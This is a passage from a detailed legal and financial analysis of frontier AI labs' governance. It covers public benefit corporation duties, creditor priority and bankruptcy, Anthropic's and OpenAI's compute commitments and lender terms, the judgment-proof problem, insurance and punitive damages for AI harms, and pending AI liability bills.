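Only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private lab worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion, so in practice only founders, major investors and perhaps a group of employees could sue. They also have the most to gain from directors favouring profit. If the same lab were listed, the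 threshold would fall to $2 million. A foundation worried about safety could then buy enough shares to sue, provided it already held them when the directors made the decision it wanted to challenge.

Even that foundation would struggle. Under section 365(c), directors do not have a conflict of interest merely because they own the company's shares, and a disinterested director's failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. Most charters shield directors from damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty, so the foundation could at best get a court order. It would have some evidence, because section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the report need not be public.

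Delaware last changed sections 365 and 367 in 2020. That reform also removed the two-thirds vote required to give up the public benefit form, so a company can now do so with board approval and an ordinary majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), which took effect in August, amended other parts of the corporate code but not these rules.

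McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted that benefit status would be "a fig leaf" for OpenAI, because a company can use the public interest as a pretext for pursuing profit and the legal form will do little to stop it. That is a fair description of a board that wants to cut corners, but benefit status also helps a board that wants to be careful, because it no longer has to pretend that caution is profitable. Labs can also write stricter terms for themselves, as OpenAI did with its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

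### Do directors use their freedom for anyone else?

Some respectable theories support leaving so much to directors. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout noted that many people besides shareholders commit things to a company that they can't easily take back. An engineer might spend three years learning how one lab trains its models, and much of that knowledge would be worthless elsewhere. Fixing everyone's share of the proceeds in advance would tempt each of them to slack, but leaving it until later would cause squabbles, and whoever was in control could take too much. Blair and Stout argued that the whole team, shareholders included, therefore gives control to a board independent of them all. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* quotes their term for such directors, "mediating hierarchs".

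The obvious objection is that only one part of the team elects the board. A further problem for a frontier lab is that the theory covers only people who put something into the company, so it leaves out someone whose hospital is hacked by a stranger using the lab's model.

Stephen Bainbridge's *Director Primacy* (2003) defends discretion on different grounds. Thousands of shareholders with different information and aims can't run a company by discussion, so someone needs the authority to decide. If judges reviewed every decision, they would end up making the decisions. But Bainbridge wanted directors to use their authority for shareholders, so his theory protects a cautious board from lawsuits but still expects its caution to benefit shareholders financially.

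More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and communities when deciding whether to sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied whether directors used this power to benefit those groups. They read the terms of more than a hundred sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all governed by such statutes. Staff and suppliers had reason to worry about these sales because private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs.

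The directors negotiated substantial premiums over the market price for shareholders, and also bargained well for executives and themselves. They very rarely restricted the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. Some deals preserved employees' pay and benefits for a limited time, but the employees generally could not enforce those terms. Some deals also included vague promises to local communities. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, a later study by the same three authors, found much the same in more than a hundred sales worth over $1 billion each, made when chief executives were talking a great deal about serving everyone.

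*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) attributes this to directors' incentives. Shareholders elect directors, who receive much of their pay in shares and get no extra pay for protecting a local community.

This is good evidence, but only about a narrow kind of decision. A sample of completed sales leaves out directors who protected their workers by turning down a bid. And by the time of a sale, most directors are about to leave, so they have less reason to care about a loyal workforce than in an ordinary year. *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk, 2016) found that companies produced more patents, and more widely cited ones, after their states passed constituency statutes. So the statutes may have changed how some companies treated their workers, though an increase in patents doesn't show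 that workers were paid more.

A public benefit corporation's board must weigh other interests, whereas constituency statutes only allow boards to do so. But this duty is unlikely to change much if directors answer to the same voters and own the same shares, and no outsider can enforce it.

### Do staff and suppliers pull labs towards profit?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to change who their directors answer to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Hart and Zingales had expected the drift toward profit to start with shareholders tempted by a takeover bid, but neither lab had many small public shareholders who might accept one. *Amoral Drift* instead attributes the drift to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company can't do without.

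The argument goes like this:

1. A frontier lab needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power.
2. A young lab can't pay for them entirely in cash, and banks won't lend to it on its prospects, so it pays partly in equity.
3. People with equity want profit and will accept risk to get it.
4. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these people can cripple the lab by withdrawing what they supply.
5. A board protected from shareholders is therefore still exposed to them and will drift towards profit.

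The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is the main evidence. Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. After the board dismissed him, outside investors began pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Employees who stood to lose a lot of money had a reason to want him back.

The first, second and fourth steps are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker. Employees who own shares may also have joined because they care about safety, and some act on that concern, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Staff who can leave easily can punish a reckless board as well as a cautious one. Money may not have been the main motive of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

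Another explanation for the drift, from McDonnell and Rozenshtein, is competition. Profit-seeking rivals can raise more money and offer engineers higher pay or faster progress, so a lab that wants to keep up has to become more like them. On this view, a lab would drift even if none of its employees owned shares. OpenAI itself said it needed a more conventional structure because donations and capped returns could not cover its costs.

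The two explanations call for different remedies. If equity is the problem, a lab can change how it pays people. The Harvard chapter suggests shares that employees receive only if the lab meets safety goals, and debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the shares of everyone who had pushed to abandon it. The chapter also acknowledges three difficulties. Somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the mission can't be trusted to do it. Share awards typically run for about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. And too few investors may be willing to accept lower returns.

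If competition is the problem, those remedies could make matters worse, because engineers and investors who dislike the terms can go to a lab that doesn't impose them. The evidence can't separate the two explanations, since OpenAI faced fierce competition while paying its staff in equity. The Harvard chapter concedes much of the point by warning that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the solution to private arrangements. Rules that bind every lab would at least stop careless labs from using looser terms to lure staff away from careful ones.

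## When do creditors come before shareholders?

As long as a company can pay its debts, its directors run it for the shareholders, and its creditors rely on their contracts. This changes when the company becomes insolvent, which means it can't pay its debts as they fall due or owes more than its assets are worth. Most of the gains and losses from the directors' decisions then fall on the creditors.

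### Who gets paid first

Creditor priority is the rule that an insolvent company pays its creditors before its shareholders, in a fixed order. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, the order is roughly this:

1. Secured creditors have a claim on particular property, called collateral, and receive what that property is worth, up to the amount of their debt.
2. Priority creditors include the lawyers and suppliers who keep the company going during the bankruptcy, employees with recent unpaid wages (up to $17,150 each) and the tax authorities.
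3. Unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. Most suppliers and bondholders belong here, and so do most people the company has injured.
4. Shareholders come last, with preferred stock ahead of common stock.

Suppose a failed company's assets sell for $100 million, including $40 million for its data centre. It owes $50 million to a bank that has the data centre as collateral, $10 million to priority creditors and $90 million to unsecured ones. The bank takes the $40 million and claims the remaining $10 million of its loan as an unsecured creditor. The priority creditors take their $10 million. That leaves $50 million to cover $100 million of unsecured claims, so each unsecured creditor gets 50 cents on the dollar. The shareholders get nothing, because they are paid only if the assets sell for more than the $150 million the company owes.

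### Why lenders get terms and not votes

A lender mainly wants its money back, and a contract can protect that interest quite well. Loan agreements commonly limit further borrowing, restrict dividends and require regular financial reports. If the company breaks one of these promises, the lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. It will often agree to wait in exchange for concessions such as a higher interest rate, more collateral or the sale of a division. Lenders therefore have much more influence over a struggling company than over a healthy one.

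Creditors also have a reason not to take over the company completely. If a creditor uses its control to treat other creditors unfairly, a bankruptcy judge can move its claim behind theirs.

Loan terms can let a lender replace a company's directors, as happened at the film studio MGM. In early 1991 MGM was losing about $1 million a day. Its bank, a Dutch arm of Crédit Lyonnais, insisted that the studio's owner, Giancarlo Parretti, hand over day-to-day control to the film executive Alan Ladd Jr. Parretti also signed papers that allowed the bank to vote his 98.5% of the shares. Two months later the bank decided that he had broken the agreement, and it used those votes to replace him and two other directors. William Allen, the judge who later wrote the *Caremark* opinion, upheld the bank's actions.

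### Why shareholders gamble when a company is failing

Allen's opinion, *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe* (1991), is best known for footnote 55, which explains why shareholders and creditors disagree when insolvency is near. He imagined a company whose only asset is a $51 million court judgment, under appeal, against someone who can afford to pay. Its only debt is $12 million owed to bondholders.

The table gives Allen's three possible results and two settlement offers, in millions of dollars.

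| What happens | Chance | Company collects | Bondholders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal court upholds the judgment | 25% | 51 | 12 | 39 |
| Appeal court reduces it | 70% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Appeal court overturns it | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average if the company fights on** | | **15.55** | **5.80** | **9.75** |
| Company settles for 12.5 | | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Company settles for 17.5 | | 17.5 | 12 | 5.5 |

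The bondholders would accept either offer, since both pay them in full. The shareholders would reject both and hold out for a settlement above $21.75 million. Fighting on is worth $9.75 million to them on average, because they keep most of a win while the bondholders bear most of a loss.

The company as a whole does better by accepting $17.5 million and refusing $12.5 million, because continuing the litigation has an expected value of $15.55 million. Directors who think only of the shareholders would refuse the $17.5 million, while directors who think only of the bondholders would accept the $12.5 million. Allen concluded that directors should consider the company as a whole when it is close to insolvency.

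### When creditors' interests begin to count

Some lawyers took Allen to mean that directors owed duties to creditors as soon as a company entered a "zone of insolvency". The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that idea in *Gheewalla* (2007). A foundation that had agreed to transfer radio licences to Clearwire, a start-up, claimed that as Clearwire ran out of money, directors chosen by Goldman Sachs had run it for Goldman's benefit. The court held that directors must keep serving the company and its shareholders until the company is actually insolvent. After that, creditors can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but they can't sue the directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty.

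The dispute in *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015) closely resembled the hypothetical in Allen's footnote. Quadrant held notes issued by Athilon, a financial company badly damaged by the 2008 crisis. An investment firm bought all of Athilon's shares and its junior notes, and the board then moved into riskier investments. Quadrant complained that the owner would enjoy the gains while the senior noteholders bore the losses. In 2014 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed this complaint because the business judgment rule protected the investments. So a Delaware board can take big risks even after insolvency, provided it honestly believes they will make the company more valuable. The court did let Quadrant go ahead with claims about payments that favoured the owner. In 2015 it ruled that a creditor needs to show only that the company was insolvent when the suit began, not that it stayed insolvent throughout.

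The UK Supreme Court drew the line earlier in *BTI v. Sequana* (2022). A company called AWA had paid its parent, Sequana, a dividend of €135 million in 2009, while it faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up a polluted American river. It entered insolvency proceedings almost ten years later. The judges held that directors must take account of creditors' interests once a company is insolvent or on the verge of it, or once an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The worse the company's position, the more weight creditors should get, and when such a liquidation becomes inevitable the shareholders' interests no longer count. A real risk of insolvency at some later date was not enough, so this claim failed. (The dividend was still unlawful under a separate statute against putting assets beyond creditors' reach.)

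The difference would matter to a lab that can pay its debts today but has a 60% chance of collapsing by spring. A British board would have to start weighing creditors' interests now, while a Delaware board could keep putting shareholders first. British directors can also become personally liable if they keep trading after they should have seen that insolvent liquidation was unavoidable and fail to do all they should to limit creditors' losses. Delaware has no such rule. Creditors can get to court slightly more easily in Delaware, though. In the UK, the claim belongs to the company, so an administrator or liquidator normally brings it, although a creditor can ask the court to act once the company is in liquidation.

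As public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic may already have to weigh their lenders' interests, although lenders can't sue to enforce that duty. No court has decided how the duty changes once such a company is insolvent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic's debt on 30 June 2026 was $6.2 billion in convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The lender can become a shareholder if the company does well, or remain a creditor and be paid before shareholders if it does badly. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, already counts the notes as shares, which is reasonable while the company's value is rising but would be a mistake in a crash.

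Anthropic can also draw on a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks and has an option to issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Its promises to buy computing power are far larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest runs to 2045.

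A widely seen figure of $750 billion in "cloud liabilities" comes from the headline of NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). It combines more than $600 billion of signed commitments with up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. The article warns against treating the total as liabilities on the company's books, so the figure was never a debt, and the November filing has since superseded it.

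How firmly these commitments bind Anthropic depends on the contract. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the main terms in a confidential draft of the prospectus from September, when the total was smaller.

| Supplier | Commitment in the September draft | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
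| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No; it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110 billion by April 2036 | No; similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract and fails to put it right |

Commitments like these differ from a loan because the lab gets computing power for each payment. They become dangerous if that computing power becomes worth less than the agreed price. If its market price fell by a fifth, a company that had to buy $900.9 billion of it at the old price would overpay by about $180 billion, which is more than all the cash Anthropic held in September. This estimate is rough because the payments stretch over almost two decades and Anthropic can cancel some of them.

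Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. The gap narrowed in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

None of this puts Anthropic near insolvency. In September, it had almost twice the cash it needed to cover the next year's commitments, and it has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. Insolvency could become a risk later if revenue stops growing while the bills continue.

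OpenAI's position is harder to assess because it has postponed its stock market listing to 2027 and hasn't published a prospectus. In November 2025, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Outlook Business reported in May 2026 that the company might use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $85 billion in 2028, and did not expect positive cash flow until 2029. A company can survive losses like these as long as investors keep funding them. If they stop, it could become insolvent quite quickly, and lenders would then gain much of the power that investors have now.

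### What lenders and suppliers can make a lab do

Broadcom supplies chips to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), each loan pays the rent on Broadcom equipment and never reaches Anthropic as cash, and the interest is added to the debt. The rate is normally 9%, but it is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

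If the borrower misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises to 13% and the lender can convert its notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. At that discount, a $1 billion note would buy about $1.18 billion of shares. These terms could make it more expensive for a lab to hold back a dangerous model, though they don't forbid it. If the lab missed its revenue condition as a result, borrowing $4 billion at the higher rate would cost it an extra $160 million a year.

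Google can likewise make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay they would allow.

A default would do more damage than a higher interest rate. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion facility to pay them. Borrowing would become harder when Anthropic most needed the money. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

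Other lenders have less say. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a separate company that will buy $63 billion of chips and equipment and rent them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if the debt were $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to monitor Anthropic closely, while the lenders have less reason to do so.

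Before the prospectus became public, Anthropic was reluctant to share its financial details with investors considering $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom did not back. Some of them declined to buy for that reason, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Sharing such details is standard practice, so a lab in demand can evidently refuse terms that most borrowers accept. The banks will also lose the security behind Anthropic's credit line if two of the three main rating agencies rate the company investment grade.

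Lenders' caution helps protect the public only from harm the lab might have to pay for. If the lab is short of cash, a lender may even want a harmful release sooner, as long as it brings in reliable revenue.

### What would happen in a bankruptcy?

Because no frontier lab has gone through bankruptcy, much of what follows is inferred from the Bankruptcy Code and cases about other kinds of companies.

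A lab that wanted to survive would probably file under Chapter 11, which stops creditors from seizing its property while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Management usually stays in place. The board normally decides whether to file, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the seven directors. The trust might therefore have more influence before a filing than after it.

The lab could ask the court for permission to abandon its computing contracts. Each supplier would then have an unsecured claim for its losses, less whatever it could earn by selling the computing power to someone else. Creditors vote on a reorganisation plan in classes. A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors voting, holding at least two thirds of the value of the claims voted, are in favour. In a class with $100 billion of voting claims, a supplier with $34 billion could therefore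 block acceptance on its own. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could gain considerable power over the future of a company that competes with them.

#### Selling the models

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell its assets with the court's approval, sometimes within weeks and without a shareholder vote. A buyer could take the model weights free of most claims against the old company. A lender whose loan was secured by the weights could normally bid the debt it was owed instead of cash.

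The trust's share gives it votes in Anthropic, not rights over Claude. If the models were sold, a buyer with an ordinary board could own them, while the trust would still elect the directors of a company with little left to run. The same would be true of the OpenAI Foundation's special voting rights. The foundation's stake of roughly 26% in OpenAI would also rank behind every creditor.

Section 363 requires sales by nonprofits to follow the state laws that protect charitable property. That requirement would apply if the OpenAI Foundation itself went bankrupt, but it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI Group, which owns the models, because OpenAI Group is a business corporation.

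A bankruptcy judge can approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer, which leaves some room to prefer a careful buyer. No court has decided how much less a public benefit corporation could accept from such a buyer when its creditors would bear the loss. The Bankruptcy Code protects personal data more explicitly. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect its customers' privacy. A lab's chat records could get similar treatment, but the Code does not provide for an ombudsman to examine whether a model is safe to sell.

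#### Keeping the company but changing its owners

If the lab reorganised instead, its creditors might exchange their debts for new shares. Section 1123(a)(6) requires the new charter to ban the issue of non-voting shares and to distribute voting power appropriately among the classes. Anthropic would have to rethink its Class N shares, which it created mainly for business partners and which generally carry no votes. The trust's share carries votes but no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit. No court has ruled on whether letting such a share elect most of the board is an "appropriate" distribution.

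Section 1129 is a bigger obstacle. If a class of unsecured creditors votes against a plan, the court can usually approve it only if those creditors are paid in full or nobody ranking below them keeps anything because of their old stake. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Norwest Bank Worthington v. Ahlers* (1988), when a farming couple wanted to keep their insolvent farm. They argued that the bank would lose nothing because their ownership was worthless. The court held that ownership counted as property even if its only value was control. By the same reasoning, unpaid creditors could probably stop the trust or the Foundation from keeping its special votes.

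The trust could reply that section 1129 also requires the choice of directors to be consistent with "public policy", and that public policy favours independent oversight of dangerous technology. It could also argue that it was receiving a new right because it was useful, not keeping an old one. No court has considered either argument in a case about an AI lab. The trust's position would be stronger if the creditors agreed to keep it, perhaps because customers and staff valued its role, or if the company could pay everyone in full.

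The trust might not be able to replace directors during the bankruptcy case. In *Johns-Manville* (1986), a federal appeals court held that shareholders of a bankrupt company can normally still call a meeting to change the board, but that a court could probably refuse if the company was insolvent, because the shareholders would no longer have any money at stake. A trust whose share has no economic value never had money at stake, so a judge could decide either that this exception doesn't apply to the trust or that the trust has no interest to protect.

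Safety laws would still apply while the lab operated in bankruptcy, but some might not apply to a buyer. California's SB 53, for example, covers companies that train frontier models. A company that bought a model from a bankrupt lab and ran it without training any of its own might fall outside the law.

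## Are people harmed by AI in the position of creditors?

Someone who wins damages against a company becomes one of its creditors. Lawyers call her an involuntary creditor because she never agreed to lend the company money. People whom a lab has not yet harmed have no such claim, but like lenders, they lose if the company's gambles fail and gain little or nothing extra if the gambles succeed.

Lenders can demand compensation and protection for the risk they take. If a company has a 10% chance of collapsing and repaying nothing, a bank must charge about 11% interest just to break even, and it can also ask for collateral and regular accounts. A hospital's patients may face the same 10% chance that criminals will use the company's model to attack the hospital, but they receive no interest and have no contract to enforce.

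If the attack happens and bankrupts the company, the patients must compete with creditors who did negotiate. Suppose a failed lab has $50 billion left for its unsecured creditors and owes $50 billion to people it has injured. The injured people would be paid in full if they were the only claimants. But if the lab also abandons its computing contracts and the suppliers claim $150 billion, the injured people get 25 cents on the dollar.

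### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay all the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this distorts the company's decisions. A company with assets A and a probability p of causing harm H expects to pay p times the smaller of H and A, because it can't lose more than it has.

Take a company with $100 million of assets and a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm. Other people expect to lose $50 million on average, but the company expects to pay only $10 million. That gap affects several decisions:

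- A precaution that costs $20 million and halves the chance of an accident would save other people $25 million on average. It would save the company $5 million, so the company skips it.
- A precaution that cuts the harm from $500 million to $200 million would save the company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.
- A product that earns $30 million looks worth $20 million to the company after expected damages. Counting everybody's losses, it is worth minus $20 million.

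The company has little reason to buy insurance either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $50 million, of which $40 million would pay for losses that its shareholders would never bear.

Borrowing makes the problem worse, as Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a bank supplies $60 million of the company's $100 million and takes the company's assets as collateral, injured people can collect at most $40 million, and the company's expected payment to them falls to $4 million.

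The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose reasonable care costs the debt-free company $8 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 8%. Under strict liability, care saves the company only $2 million in expected damages, so it isn't worth the cost. Under negligence, care saves the company the full $10 million, so it is. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with few assets a stronger incentive to take care. But the victims of a careful company get nothing, and courts have to determine what reasonable care is, which is hard when the technology is new.

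### Are frontier labs judgment-proof?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) asks whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI developers. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most insurance a single company can buy. The paper concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Its figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. In September 2026, Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could now pay $20 billion.

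No lab could pay for the harm in the worst cases. In the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagined an AI system that killed a million people. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million. By that measure the loss would exceed $13 trillion, over ten times what Anthropic was worth when it went public.

The problem is also serious when small companies build products on a lab's model. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that can cheaply give automated legal help to thousands of people but could not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Their terms of service often also limit what users can claim, so victims would want to sue the lab.

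Although Trout works for a company that insures AI, he doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason labs take risks. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter at least as much. This is a guess about two men's characters, but it does point to a weakness in the simple model, which leaves out future profits and everything executives want besides money.

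### Harms that never become debts

Unlike a debt, many of the harms that people fear from AI have no known debtor, fixed amount or due date. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil, who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, gives examples of harms that liability can't address. Misinformation that damages an election hurts everyone a little and is unlikely to give anyone a claim. If a lab publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading labs then cut corners to stay ahead, no court could sensibly trace a later accident to the publication. A foreign developer may have no property that an American court can seize.

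Some victims find out too late that they have been harmed. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that shareholders commonly remain liable for a dissolved company's debts for only three to five years, while some hazards stay hidden for much longer. A catastrophe may also leave no working courts or living claimants.

So creditor-like protection suits some harms much better than others. It suits a hospital that can document the harm with repair bills and server logs, but it doesn't help a voter misled by a fake video.

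### Finding more money for victims

Victims could get more of a failed company's money or also collect from someone else. The table applies five rules to the company above after it has borrowed from the bank. The company has $100 million of assets, owes $60 million on a secured loan and has caused $500 million of harm.

| Rule | Bank gets ($ million) | Injured people get ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
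| Present law | 60 | 40 |
| A quarter of the bank's loan loses its priority | 47 | 53 |
| Injured people come first | 0 | 100 |
| Shareholders pay the shortfall | 60 | 500, if every shareholder can pay |
| The company must carry $300 million of insurance | 60 | 340 |

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried proposed a rule like the second in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996). They objected that a company and its bank can agree on collateral at the expense of people who can't change their own terms in response. If injured people ranked higher, the bank would have to charge for the risk or insist on precautions, which would give it a reason to protect them. The usual objection is that loans would cost more, even for careful borrowers. Labs could also avoid the rule by leasing their chips, as Anthropic does, because leased equipment generally belongs to the lessor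 and isn't available to the lab's creditors. Even with absolute priority, injured people can't collect more than the company has, so in this example four fifths of the harm would remain unpaid.

Hansmann and Kraakman went further and proposed ending limited liability for injuries. A shareholder with 1% of the company would owe 1% of the $460 million shortfall, or $4.6 million. Hansmann and Kraakman later argued that contracts and regulation protect everyone except shareholders well enough. Their earlier proposal supports this argument, because running a company for its shareholders is much easier to defend if they pay for all the damage it does.

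There is also evidence that companies exploit limited liability. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies have put their dangerous businesses into separate subsidiaries so that victims could not reach the rest of the group's money. An AI company could do the same with its riskiest agents.

But unlimited liability would be hard to apply to a listed lab. If unpaid claims came to ten times the company's value, a saver with $1,000 of its shares in an index fund might owe $10,000 for decisions she knew nothing about. Victims might have to pursue shareholders in thousands of lawsuits, and careful investors could sell their shares to people with too few assets to pay. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* therefore proposes holding liable whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrong, which would usually take a single lawsuit. This would suit SpaceX and Meta, where it is obvious who is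 in charge. It would suit Anthropic less well, because it covers controllers who own no shares and so might reach the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no fortune to pay claims with.

### Insurance in place of a lender

An insurer can protect the public in some of the ways a bank protects itself. It can charge an AI company more for dangerous conduct, inspect the company, and refuse cover until it improves. The premium in effect replaces the interest a bank would charge for bearing risk, which the public has no way to charge.

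This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is. In Shavell's model, companies with compulsory full insurance take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and no care if they can't. An insurer could probably check whether a lab keeps its model weights on a secure system, but it would have more trouble judging whether engineers took a worrying test result seriously.

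Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warned that financial requirements can shut out companies that should be in business. For example, a chemical plant with a tiny chance of a $2 million accident may be able to pay for its average losses without having $2 million in assets. This is a weak objection to imposing requirements on a handful of very rich labs, but a strong one to imposing them on a start-up that uses their models.

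Trout recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He would not let labs meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual and suggests that the rest of the industry share whatever a bankrupt lab could not pay. American nuclear operators already do something similar. Each buys its own insurance, and if that runs out, they all contribute to a common pool, up to a total of about $16 billion.

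Sharing the cost would give labs a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than any outside insurer. But they are bitter rivals and might not want to open their records. $16 billion or $20 billion is also a small part of what a catastrophe could cost, so the inspections would probably do more good than the money.

### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making AI labs pay damages for risking a catastrophe before one happens. If a lab caused a smaller accident that revealed such a risk, a court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the lab had risked.

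*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* argues that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which the lab could never pay for. The expected loss is $10 billion. Suppose the same carelessness has a one in ten chance of first causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. If a court would charge the lab an extra $100 billion for that accident, the lab's expected payment before the release would also be $10 billion.

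The example also shows the method's difficulties. Nobody knows whether the probability is really one in 1,000, and a tenfold mistake could change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars. The award is also a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damages will seldom be constitutional. An award of $100 billion might bankrupt the lab, which would bring back the original problem. Finally, Weil accepts that the method does nothing about catastrophes that come without a smaller accident first, as some may.

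*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also concedes that labs might learn to prevent the minor accidents that reveal a danger without making a catastrophe less likely. It proposes large damages if the fix for a minor accident would also have made a disaster much less likely, and small damages if not. That seems right in principle, but a jury would have to decide how much the fix would have reduced the risk of disaster, which AI researchers themselves dispute.

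By February 2026 Weil had combined these ideas in a talk, announced by Harvard College (2026), that outlined strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The punitive damages conflict slightly with the insurance requirements, because insurers prefer predictable costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure.

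### Bills on AI liability

American lawmakers have mostly worked on the earlier problem of whether a victim can win a case against a developer at all. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a test of existing law, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*. The plaintiff has sued the company that made a chatbot, rather than its users, alleging that the chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request.

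The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would apply ordinary product liability to AI and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow claims for negligence and strict liability. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a company's liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

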